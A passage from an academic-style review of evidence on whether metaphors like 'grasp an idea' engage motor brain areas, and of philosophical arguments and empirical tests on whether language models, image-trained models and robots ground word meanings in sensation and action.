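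Desai also took part in the experiments led by Lai, Reilly, Johari and Fernandino. Much of the evidence for motor involvement in metaphor therefore comes from one network of researchers, and some of it relies on the same set of sentences. Work by Romero Lauro, Cacciari and Zhang provides some independent support, but a large replication by a new team would be more informative than another small positive result.

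### Rough days, sweet looks and running highways

Metaphors of touch and taste can be matched with literal sentences more closely than action metaphors can, because the experimenter can change a single word. In 2012, Simon Lacey and colleagues played recordings of sentences such as "She had a rough day" and "She had a bad day" to seven people. The texture metaphors produced more activity in brain areas that also responded when the same people felt textures. In a 2014 study of 26 people, Francesca Citron and Adele Goldberg reported that "She looked at him sweetly" activated areas involved in taste more than "She looked at him kindly" did. The same areas also responded to single taste words.

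Casasanto and Gijssels accept neither result as evidence of simulation. The areas active in Lacey's experiment are in the parietal lobe, which processes far more than touch, and the taste areas are active in many other tasks. They would have accepted activity in the hand area of the touch cortex as evidence of simulation.

An experiment on motion comes closer to their standard. Ayse Saygin and colleagues compared "The highway runs from Modesto to Fresno" with "Modesto and Fresno are in California". The first sentence produced slightly more activity in MT+, an area specialised for seeing motion. The position of MT+ varied between people by as much as a centimetre, so the researchers located it separately in each of 13 volunteers. Several other experiments on figurative motion used one location for everybody and found activity near MT+ but not in it.

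But sentences that say a highway "runs" somewhere may not be metaphorical. *Motor activation in literal and non-literal sentences* treats them as literal, since adding "metaphorically speaking" to a remark about where a road goes would sound strange. Readers may also visualize the road's path, which would activate visual areas without helping them understand anything abstract.

### Idioms

Researchers tested idioms to see whether habit explains the motor activity, but the results conflict. Boulenger and Johari reported effects on or in motor cortex, while Raposo, Cacciari and the 2013 experiment did not. Reviewers also describe Romero Lauro's result differently. Desai writes that Romero Lauro found motor activity for idioms, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as only a trend.

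Some of the disagreement comes from the sentences used in the experiments. Desai complains that several experiments mixed idioms with metaphors such as "He grasped the idea." People can also grasp a theory or a situation, but "spill the beans" no longer means revealing a secret if the beans become marbles. Other phrases were given without context. A volunteer who reads "John scraped the barrel" may picture a man with a barrel, and then motor activity would be evidence about literal language. In Boulenger's 2012 experiment, half the sentences were idioms and almost all contained actions, so the volunteers may have noticed the pattern and developed a strategy.

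In *How the Context Matters*, Cuccio, Ambrosecchia and colleagues (2014) put a context sentence before each idiom to address its ambiguity. Volunteers responded to the idiom with a hand or a foot, and the researchers reported that the context changed the motor effect of the same words. This supports the idea that the effect depends on the listener's interpretation as well as the verb, though hand and foot responses can't show which brain areas are responsible.

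Desai has proposed a way to reconcile the results. He re-analysed the 2013 data and found that idioms activated the right caudate, a deep brain structure that helps to select actions, more than abstract sentences did. He suggested that people ground idioms in a general plan for an action and metaphors in a more detailed simulation. This could explain the Parkinson's result, since the disease disrupts circuits that include the caudate.

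Desai calls the evidence preliminary. The caudate also helps control attention and thought, which could explain its activity. He argued against that explanation because the metaphors were about as difficult as the idioms but did not activate the caudate. However, he examined the caudate after the expected areas had shown no effect. If activity in the motor cortex, the parietal lobe or the caudate can count as evidence of grounding, almost any result will support the claim.

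### Which areas count as motor

In a 2015 review, Casasanto and Gijssels found almost no evidence that people simulate the source domains of metaphors. They count only activity in areas specialised for one sense or for movement, which for "grasping the explanation" means the hand areas of primary motor and premotor cortex. This excludes the parietal activity in Desai's experiments. They also discounted some of the remaining positive results, including Romero Lauro's, because the researchers had not used the strictest statistical tests.

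Desai concluded in 2021 that metaphors are grounded in sensory and motor systems. He argued that the motor system is much larger than primary motor cortex. In macaques, only about 35% of the nerve fibres in the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord start in primary motor cortex, and the rest come from premotor, parietal and other areas. He also argued that well-chosen control sentences remove the effects of attention, grammar and silent speech. A critic who still attributes the parietal activity to something else should name it and show that it could activate that area.

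A general sense of amount may explain the grip-force results of Shibata and colleagues, but this explanation is less convincing for "grasped the concept", which mentions no amount.

The more serious objection applies even if the experiments have no confound. Casasanto and Gijssels can accept that the parietal area plans grasps and still question what it does when someone reads "grasped the idea". It might re-run part of a grasp, or it might hold an amodal concept of grasping that also guides the hand. Both possibilities predict more activity for "grasped" than for "understood", so better control sentences can't separate them.

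The strict rule also has a weakness, because it assumes that a simulation must reach the hand areas. Planning a grasp could itself be a simulation, and Gallese and Lakoff expected abstract concepts to use secondary areas cut off from the details of movement. The rule can therefore identify clear evidence for simulation, but it is a poor way to show that simulation is absent. Casasanto and Gijssels went further and suggested that the brain represents source domains in multimodal or amodal areas. Their suggestion depends on the hand areas being inactive, which experiments with 12 to 27 people can't establish.

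Desai's evidence supports a narrower claim than his conclusion. Compared with abstract sentences, familiar action metaphors probably produce more activity in an area also used to plan hand actions. That is compatible with weak embodiment, but also with the view that concepts are amodal and that activity spreads from them to the planning area. The evidence doesn't show that anyone needs this area to understand an idea.

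### An experiment that could decide

The parietal planning area responds to what an action is for and isn't organized by body part, so comparing hand metaphors with leg metaphors won't settle whether metaphors engage it. According to Desai and colleagues, the area is more active when people grasp an object than when they point at one. Researchers could therefore compare "The minister grasped the problem" with "The minister pointed to the problem". Both sentences are familiar and use a hand verb for something abstract, but only the first should involve simulating a grasp.

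Researchers could train a program to distinguish real grasping from real pointing by the pattern of activity in this area and in premotor cortex, then test it on the activity that the two sentences evoke. They would also test it on "The minister understood the problem" and "The minister mentioned the problem". If it could distinguish only the first pair, the action verbs would be responsible. If it could also distinguish the second pair, that would be the first good sign that the concept of understanding itself draws on grasping.

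Even if the first experiment succeeded, the activity could have spread from an amodal concept, so a second, preregistered experiment would need to disrupt the parietal planning area with TMS. Volunteers would answer questions that depend on the metaphor, such as whether someone with a firm grasp of algebra is likely to lose it under pressure, and similar questions about someone with a thorough understanding of algebra. If the pulses impaired only the answers about grasping, the planning area would contribute to the metaphor's meaning, and the simplest amodal account would be wrong. If a large experiment found no difference between the two kinds of question, the parietal activity would most likely be a by-product.

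## What each position implies for machines that learn language

A language model that learns only from text has no motor system, so what "grasp" can mean to it depends on which position is right. If strong simulation is right and applies to machines, the model lacks the meaning of "grasp a cup". On Lakoff's view, it also lacks much of the meaning of "grasp an idea", because the metaphor depends on physical grasping. Under weak simulation, the model might have enough of the meaning for most conversation but lack the details of a grasp, such as how hard to squeeze an egg. On an amodal account, a concept of grasping needs no sensory or motor content, though something still has to connect it to real grasps. Pluralists such as Dove think people hold part of a word's meaning in language itself, and a text-only model may have a lot of that part.

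All this assumes that machines need whatever people need. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) separates the claim that human thought depends on the senses from the claim that all possible thought does. Aquinas accepted only the first, since he believed that angels think without senses. Barsalou, too, allows that artificial systems might have amodal concepts. Experiments on human motor cortex therefore can't show what a machine needs. But if people can understand "grasp" without using the hand area, it is harder to argue that having no hands prevents a machine from understanding the word.

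### "Grasp" in three systems

A machine's words could be grounded in three ways. Borrowed grounding connects a word to the world through the people who wrote the text the machine learned from. Perceptual grounding connects a word to images, sounds or other sensor data. Action-based grounding connects a word to what the machine does and what happens as a result.

| System | What "grasp" can connect to | Grounding of "grasp" |
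|---|---|---|
| Text only | Other words, written by people who have grasped things | Borrowed |
| Text with images | Pictures of hands closing on objects | Borrowed and perceptual |
| Robot that also acts | Its own camera images, joint positions, movements and their results | Borrowed, perceptual and action-based |

A text-only model represents each word or part of a word as a vector, a long list of numbers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model after each error. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. "Grasp" should end up close to both "grip" and "understand", because people write about grasping cups and grasping ideas. The model therefore learns the literal and metaphorical uses from the same kind of data.

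Models that also learn from images can connect "grasp" to the look of fingers around a handle, though a picture doesn't record how hard the hand is squeezing. One such model, CLIP (2021), learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and to give mismatched pictures and captions different ones.

A robot can be designed to connect the word "grasp" to most of Gallese and Lakoff's grasp schema, with a gripper in place of the hand. In the 2022 system SayCan, however, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software moves the robot. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that the language model's training doesn't depend on whether these movements succeed. In that model, "grasp" has only the connections learned from text. The arrangement resembles Mahon and Caramazza's account of people, in which the concept is separate from the motor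 system but can activate it.

Newer robots separate language from action less. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe "vision language action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from language, images, data on the robot's own position and recorded movements. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. The models are more like Pulvermüller's circuits, which link a word to the action it names.

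A robot that learned "grasp" by grasping might later process "Harry picked up the glass" without using any of the states that control its gripper. Its training would have grounded the word in action, but the robot would not be simulating the action when it processed the sentence. If Casasanto is right that people with different bodies form different concepts, a robot with two flat metal fingers should also have a different concept of "grasp" from ours.

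### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument against text-only models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could never learn what the messages mean, because it has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

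They expected its answers to reveal this. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would fail to give a suitable reply. But as *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes, language models often give plausible answers to such questions. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world, which gives models an elementary grasp of meaning. The octopus also had a harder task, because it had only two people's messages to learn from, while language models learn from vast collections of text that describe coconuts, catapults and much else.

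If a model's answers are good, the argument has to rest on what the answers mean. Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. By this definition, an octopus that doesn't intend to tell anyone about coconuts means nothing by its reply, however useful the reply is. Better answers alone therefore wouldn't weaken the argument, but someone who doesn't accept the definition has little reason to accept the conclusion.

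The story also shows that having a body is not enough to understand words. Octopuses are good at grasping things, but this one can't use its experience to understand "grasp", because it doesn't know which signal goes with the action. SayCan has the same gap between its language model and its gripper.

### Harnad's robot test

In *Language Writ Large*, a paper written as a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) argues that ChatGPT does not understand language, but admits that we don't understand how it performs so well. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. Indirect grounding depends on direct grounding, as in the zebra example, but a text-only model has only descriptions, even of horses and stripes.

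Harnad compares two versions of the Turing Test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its performance from a person's. One version tests only written conversation. In the other, a robot must also match people's ability to deal with the things their words refer to. Harnad (2025) wrote in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that grounding requires the robot's abilities, and that both sensing and movement are critical.

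Harnad supports the distinction with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle argued that a person could follow a program's instructions by hand and produce good Chinese answers without understanding any Chinese. Harnad argues that nobody could take the robot's place this way, because seeing and moving involve more than following instructions. This removes one objection to the claim that a robot understands, but it doesn't prove the claim. Harnad also believes that understanding feels like something to a person, and that even building a robot that passed his test wouldn't explain this feeling.

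People born without hands pose a problem for any strict version of the requirement, since they know as much about hand actions as other people do. Harnad can reply that they have plenty of other direct grounding, and could learn "grasp" from watching others and from a definition such as "close the hand around". By the same reasoning, a machine might not need a gripper to learn "grasp" if enough of its other words had direct grounding. A robot with every human ability would have more than enough, so the test doesn't show how much grounding a machine needs at minimum.

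### Reference from training history

Philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reached a more favourable conclusion about chatbots in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first posted in 2023 and published in its final form in 2026. They separate five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of perceptions and movements.
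- Relational grounding connects a word to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch doesn't explain what makes the image about pitches. The same problem applies to brains. If someone understands "grasp" by re-running a motor pattern, something must still make that pattern about grasping. The obvious candidate is its history, since the pattern developed through real grasps.

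Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the difference with an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. Millions of people receive it at birth, and developers train a model to predict the next few seconds of each recording. This model would have rich connections between the word "grasp", the sight of closing fingers and the signals that move them. But it would still be predicting recordings of other people's lives, just as a language model predicts other people's text. The recordings would contain much more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see this as a difference of degree.

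On one account, referential grounding has two conditions. A system's internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved that state because it carries the information. On this account, text can satisfy the information condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because their words connect, through other speakers, to people who have.

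Fine-tuning, further training that shapes how a chatbot answers, can satisfy the condition about history. In one common method, people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and developers adjust the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. If one question is whether an adult can grasp a melon with one hand, an internal state that carries information about hands and melons would help the model answer correctly, so training would tend to preserve that state. The model would also misrepresent the world when it answered wrongly. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the possibility of such error essential to representing the world.

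By this standard, a text-only chatbot may refer to grasping while CLIP does not, because CLIP is trained to match pictures to captions, with no standard of truth. This contrast seems too sharp, since most captions describe their pictures correctly and matching them therefore rewards accuracy indirectly. The people who rate a chatbot's answers also judge accuracy indirectly, relying mostly on what they already believe or can look up.

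*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a related objection to the argument about chatbots. Philosophers developed the theory behind the two conditions with animals in mind, whose internal states survived because they helped with activities such as feeding and fleeing. Fine-tuning selects for adequate language, and its connection to the world comes from the human raters. Cojocariu concludes that no test in language can distinguish real grounding from a good enough command of words. The objection has less force against robots whose training depends on whether they lift the cup.

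### Whether borrowed grounding counts

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. In their view, models exploit text that people have already grounded, and any grasp of meaning the models seem to have derives from human experience.

They express this mathematically. Let *h* be a person's situation, such as wondering whether a melon fits in one hand. *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) is the set of statements that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human writing. *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

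*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

meaning that everything in the model's set is also in the human one. If the model adds a statement that the human sources don't support, Floridi and colleagues call it a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

People can also pick up a melon and find out for themselves, a route this comparison leaves out. Floridi and colleagues represent this route with an "experience arrow" from the person to the world, which the language model lacks. Harnad thinks the arrow is a pale abstraction of what grounding requires. It doesn't show what a person has to be able to do with a melon, and a robot's designers would have to build those abilities.

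Floridi and colleagues agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a text-only model is connected to the world through people. They disagree about whether this connection can give the model's words a meaning of their own. The uranium example is a good reason to think it can, at least for reference. But someone who has never seen uranium has handled metal and felt heavy objects, and can build on that experience. A text-only model has no such experience and relies entirely on other people's, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept is a substantial difference from people.

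Their argument also poses little challenge to strong simulation. They claim only that a model's internal states can be about things in the world, not that the model understands language. A supporter of strong simulation could therefore accept that a chatbot's "grasp" refers to grasping and still deny that the chatbot understands the word.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or mental imagery. His first example is a being that has never seen or touched anything but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a being, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to believe it is possible unless someone can show that thinking depends on sensing. He argues that research on human concepts shows at most that some of those concepts depend on the senses.

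Chalmers then gives the being the ability to receive and produce language, but no other senses. It could think about Barack Obama, because its use of the name would connect to him through other speakers. But its concepts of red and of bodily actions such as walking and dancing would be only partial. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses beyond language is not enough to rule out thought or understanding, not that language models are beings of this kind.

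A pure thinker would only partly understand "grasp a cup", because the phrase describes a bodily action. But Chalmers thinks such a being could have concepts of mental actions such as judging and deciding, and understanding an idea seems to belong with these. If so, it could understand the word "understand" better than the phrase "grasp a cup". This reverses Lakoff's order, in which the physical concept comes first and gives structure to the abstract one.

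Lakoff would probably reject the starting point, since he traces concepts of quantity to bodily experience as well. Machery's evidence about number counts against that view, but it comes from people, including babies, with working senses. Chalmers admits that his own arguments are far from conclusive.

Chalmers also raises a problem for the distinction between borrowed and perceptual grounding. A computer stores a picture as numbers, which someone could give to a text-only model as text. It seems odd that a change of file format should decide whether the model has a concept that depends on seeing. Chalmers tentatively suggests that such a model might be sensing in a way. The source of the data may matter more than its format. The sentence "a hand holds a cup" describes what a person noticed, whereas a list of pixel values comes from a camera.

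### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a middle position. (Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California is not the Srini Narayanan who wrote KARMA.) They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think prediction is possible without grounding, since language models do it well. They argue that the other three require an environment that responds consistently to what the system does, but that this environment can be digital.

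Their example is a language model that works on the internet, stores notes in files and writes its own tools. A person asks it to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare what each brings in, and do more of whatever pays best. The person helps with tasks such as identity checks but contributes no ideas.

A system that can operate a computer but has no body could have action-based grounding for some words and not others. It can delete a file and check that the file is gone, which connects "delete" to something it does. Its grounding for "grasp a cup" is still only borrowed. A machine's grounding therefore has to be judged word by word, and having a body matters most for words about the body and its actions.

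Ma and Narayanan largely accept this limit. They argue that a system could in principle learn how physical objects behave from images and sound, but concede that having a body may be the only practical way to learn this. They also say that intelligence doesn't require this knowledge, which follows from their definition of intelligence but doesn't settle whether an intelligent system without it would fully understand "grasp".

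### Whether metaphor could carry grounding upward in a machine

Gardner describes Srini Narayanan as a senior research director at Google DeepMind in Zurich. Narayanan's 2025 book with Lakoff presents a theory about brains, but the theory also suggests what a machine would need to get from understanding "grasping a cup" to understanding "grasping an idea".

Lakoff and Narayanan think children learn simple metaphors from bodily experience before they learn language. A text-only model can't do that, but it can still learn the mapping from text. People write about firm grasps of algebra and slippery arguments, as well as about ropes and wet glasses, so a model could learn that things held firmly are hard to lose in both domains. But a metaphor can pass on only the grounding that its source domain has, so if "grasp a cup" has borrowed grounding, "grasp an idea" does too.

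KARMA, which had no legs or sensors, shows that a program can draw metaphorical conclusions without any grounding of its own. To pass grounding upward as Lakoff and Narayanan say people do, a machine would need more:

1. Its own experience of the source domain, such as reaching for objects, holding them and dropping them.
2. Something of its own in the target domain, such as an internal difference between understanding a thing and being puzzled by it.
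3. Regular occurrence of the two together, so that training links them.
4. Connections that carry conclusions from grasping to understanding, and that can be switched off when the topic really is a cup.

A robot might meet these conditions for grasping. When it picks up an unfamiliar object, it can turn it over, measure its weight, and then better predict how it will behave. If one network controlled the grip and tracked how accurate its predictions were, holding and understanding would often occur together, as they might for a baby with a toy. Other metaphors would be harder. A robot can have a temperature sensor, but linking warmth to affection also requires affection, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a machine.

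The order of learning may also matter. Developers often build robot models from language models already trained on text, as Google did with PaLM-E in 2023. Such a model learns the phrase "grasp the idea" from text before it controls a gripper. Later training might ground "grasp the cup" in action and leave "grasp the idea" as it was. Many adults may also ground only the literal phrase in action, if the figurative "grasp" is a second meaning for them. The robot's experience would contribute to the metaphor only if changing what it had learned about holding objects also changed what it concluded about slippery ideas.

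## What tests of language models, image-trained models and robots show

Most tests of grounding in machines compare a model's descriptions of words with people's. They usually use sensorimotor norms, because these already record how thousands of people connect words with the senses and the body. In the largest set, the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated almost 40,000 English words from 0 to 5. The ratings measure how strongly people experience each word's meaning through six senses (the traditional five and interoception) and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm or the foot and leg.

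Researchers give a model the same instructions and calculate the correlation between its ratings and the human averages. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. People disagree with one another, so careful studies also estimate a human ceiling, the correlation that two separate groups of people would reach. Another method, representational similarity analysis, uses all the ratings at once to calculate the distance between each pair of words. People's ratings should put "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses", and the analysis measures how similar the model's distances are to people's.

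### Ratings of the senses and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on sensory, motor and non-sensorimotor scales. The non-sensorimotor scales, such as those for how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, did not ask directly about the senses or movement. For each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. All six of these results on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4.

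Xu and colleagues suggested that the motor results were poor because writers may seldom describe movements in detail, or because knowledge of movement may depend more on performing it. People also agree less in their ratings of movement than in their ratings of the senses. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), people rated words in sentences, and each person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at an average of about 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions. This disagreement can't be the whole explanation for the poor motor results, because the comparison with individual people already allows for it.

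Developers have since replaced all four models. The closest thing to a retest is a rating experiment by Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*. They tested 21 newer models with a different set of norms, in which people had rated 751 nouns on 14 scales. These are some of the correlations with human ratings:

| Model | Sensory scales | Movement scale | All 14 scales |
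|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The estimated human ceiling averaged 0.87 across the 14 scales, so the strongest models now rate sensory content almost as people do. Within a family, larger models were usually much better at rating the senses, but little better at rating movement. The best models have therefore largely lost the weakness in rating the senses that Xu and colleagues found, but they still seem weak at rating movement.

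The second conclusion is less secure because it depends on only one scale, self-motion. That scale doesn't separate the hand from the foot, so it can't show how well a model links "grasp" to the hand. Newer versions have also replaced the leading models in the table, and no retest of the newer versions with the Lancaster norms has been found.

### Teaching a model the ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, on human sensorimotor ratings to bring its ratings closer to people's. They then had it rate other words. Training on English ratings raised the similarity between the model's and people's distances between words from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised the English result to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training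 on them also raised the similarity for actions from about 0.1 to 0.35.

Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, and on 5 of the 11 scales it didn't improve the model's ratings at all. The successful training may therefore have worked partly by teaching the model how people use rating scales. It must have taught more than individual answers, since the benefit carried over to new words and another language.

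Wu and colleagues describe the result as a step towards more embodied and grounded representations. The model's ratings do look much more human, but it gained only more information from people, not a camera or gripper, so its grounding still depends on their bodily experience.

In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) looked for sensorimotor information in the word vectors of much older systems. Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT learned these vectors from text, without human ratings. The researchers trained a small network to predict a word's 11 Lancaster ratings from its vector, then tested it on words it had not seen. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, its average squared error was 0.016 or 0.017, depending on the vectors, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. The vectors therefore contain some sensorimotor information, but the network needed training on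 human ratings to extract it.

The errors were smallest for taste and smell, which Gupta and colleagues took as a sign that text conveys these senses well. The errors may also be small because most words have little to do with either sense. In the data that Wu and colleagues used, most ratings for taste and smell were below 1 out of 5, so a prediction near zero would rarely be far wrong.

Gupta and colleagues also had their network rate invented words, then asked 281 students to choose which ones best fitted each sense or part of the body. The network gave "crilollering" the highest possible rating for hearing. Its ratings correlated reliably with the students' choices on 6 of the 11 scales, including the one for the hand and arm (0.43) but not the one for the foot and leg. The invented words name nothing that anyone has experienced, so the students' choices and the network's ratings must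 both have depended on the words' resemblance to real ones. People and a network can therefore give a word similar sensory associations without either having experienced what it names.

### Whether training on images helps

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text. The image-trained models improved most on scales related to vision, which included touch and how easy a thing is to imagine. A scale's connection with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Training on images is a plausible cause, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways.

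Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a closer comparison by including several pairs in which developers had built an image-trained model from a text-only one. The 30 models they tested answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can usually answer by imagining a situation, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. In four matched pairs, the image-trained model scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% correctly, compared with 86% for people.

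The models had the most trouble with visual questions, on which the best model scored 61% and people scored 85%. On questions about the other senses, the best model slightly outscored people. Many of the visual questions involved imagining a shape being rotated, cut or folded, so they tested spatial reasoning as well as knowledge of how things look. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions raised its score on questions about the body from 48% to 65%, but people scored 90%.

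These models mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The small effect of images is harder to dismiss, because newer pairs of models show no benefit either. In the rating experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, the text-only Qwen3 8B's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.52 for the version that handles both images and text. The text-only version also scored higher in the smaller pair. Chlapanis and colleagues caution that the versions may differ in other parts of their training.

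Yang and colleagues blame the kind of images developers use. A captioned still picture shows how a scene looks from outside at one moment, but rarely what moving an elbow feels like. Video, touch sensors or a robot's own movements might help more.

### What models list when nobody names the senses

A rating question names the feature being rated. Asking how strongly a word relates to emotion, for example, doesn't test whether a model would mention emotion unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also used property generation, in which people or models list whatever they associate with a word. They repeated two such experiments on abstract words with the same 21 models.

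In the first, the models gave four associations, situations or properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The example in the instructions was "sympathy", with the answers "hug, friends, joy, sun". Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor ("hug"), social ("friends"), internal states and emotion ("joy"), and verbal association ("sun"). The researchers ran every model ten times and calculated how often each category occurred for each word.

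| Source of the answers | Internal states and emotion | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The models produced about as many sensorimotor answers as people did, but often for different words. No model's average correlation with people was above 0.38, and larger models were not reliably better. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

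In the second experiment, the models wrote five clues to help a partner guess a word. The instructions asked them to describe the word's meaning rather than list whatever it brought to mind. The best correlation for the 235 abstract words was 0.37, with a human ceiling of 0.92, so the gap doesn't depend on one set of words or instructions.

On the 93 words that appeared in both the first experiment and the rating experiment, the models reached an average of 78% of the human ceiling in the rating task and 32% in the listing task. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have information about the senses, feelings and social life but don't draw on it as people do when describing words freely.

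### How much of the gap is about grounding

Chlapanis and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. When they asked three leading models for 8 or 12 properties instead of 4, the share that described internal states was still at most about half the human share. Telling the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing made all three match people less well. When asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, Claude Opus 4.6 improved its match with people from 0.27 to 0.34, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed.

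Chatbot training seems to explain part of the gap. The researchers compared two chatbots with their untuned versions, which had not had this training. The untuned Qwen3 8B scored 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the chatbot version under the same conditions, and gave more answers about internal states. It also scored higher than any chatbot in the main experiment. The comparison is imperfect because untuned models need several example answers to follow the task, and these influence what they write. Still, it suggests that models learn more about feelings from text than chatbots' answers show.

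The human ceiling may also be too high for a fair comparison. It is an estimate of how well two groups of people would agree if they answered in the same language and the same team sorted their answers. In the first experiment, the original words were German, the models received English translations, and a different coder sorted their answers. The choice of coder could matter, since two of the paper's authors chose the same category only 69% of the time. Replacing the coding model with these human coders hardly changed the models' scores, but a better test would have one coder sort both the models' answers and the original human ones. The second experiment avoids the translation problem but not the coding problem, and its gap is nearly as large.

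The models have trouble freely describing both abstract and concrete words as people do. For concrete words, their correlations with people ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, against a ceiling of 0.92. Abstract words are harder for them, but these results don't fully support Chlapanis and colleagues' description of the gap as specific to abstract words.

The shortage of feelings fits the argument that Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio, Iacoboni and colleagues make in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025). They argue that models need internal embodiment, roughly the body's own states and drives, as well as ways to interact with the outside world. On that view, cameras and grippers alone would not give a model what people draw on to understand "sympathy". The result for untuned models leaves open a simpler remedy, since changing how chatbots are trained might recover some of the missing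 answers.

### Looking for the senses inside a model

Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine whether Gemma 3 4B and 12B represent these dimensions internally. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content.

The researchers chose 425 nouns, most of them strongly sensorimotor, emotional or social and the rest highly abstract. They had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun, then removed the noun and recorded which of Gemma's features were active just before it supplied the missing word. A feature became a candidate if it was regularly active for at least five nouns of one kind. They then compared the candidates' activity with the human ratings of the 751 nouns from the rating experiment.

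For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, sometimes more strongly than the model's own ratings did. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because picking the best of many candidates favours those that fit by chance. The features also didn't match their labels exactly. For example, one that tracked ratings of self-motion responded to forceful or momentous events in general.

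The features can affect what the model writes. When the researchers fixed the best social feature at a high level in the 4B model, the share of social answers rose by 14.7 percentage points. Doing the same with the best motor feature raised the share of sensorimotor answers by 4.7 points. This is good evidence that the model has usable information about these dimensions, but not that it simulates experience, because a feature that becomes active before the names of foods could represent food as a topic without representing any taste. Chlapanis and colleagues leave open whether language models have, or could acquire, circuits that simulate experience.

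### Metaphors and spatial patterns

None of these tests measures whether a model's understanding of "grasp an idea" depends on what it has learned about grasping objects, and we found no published test that does. Researchers have studied other metaphors.

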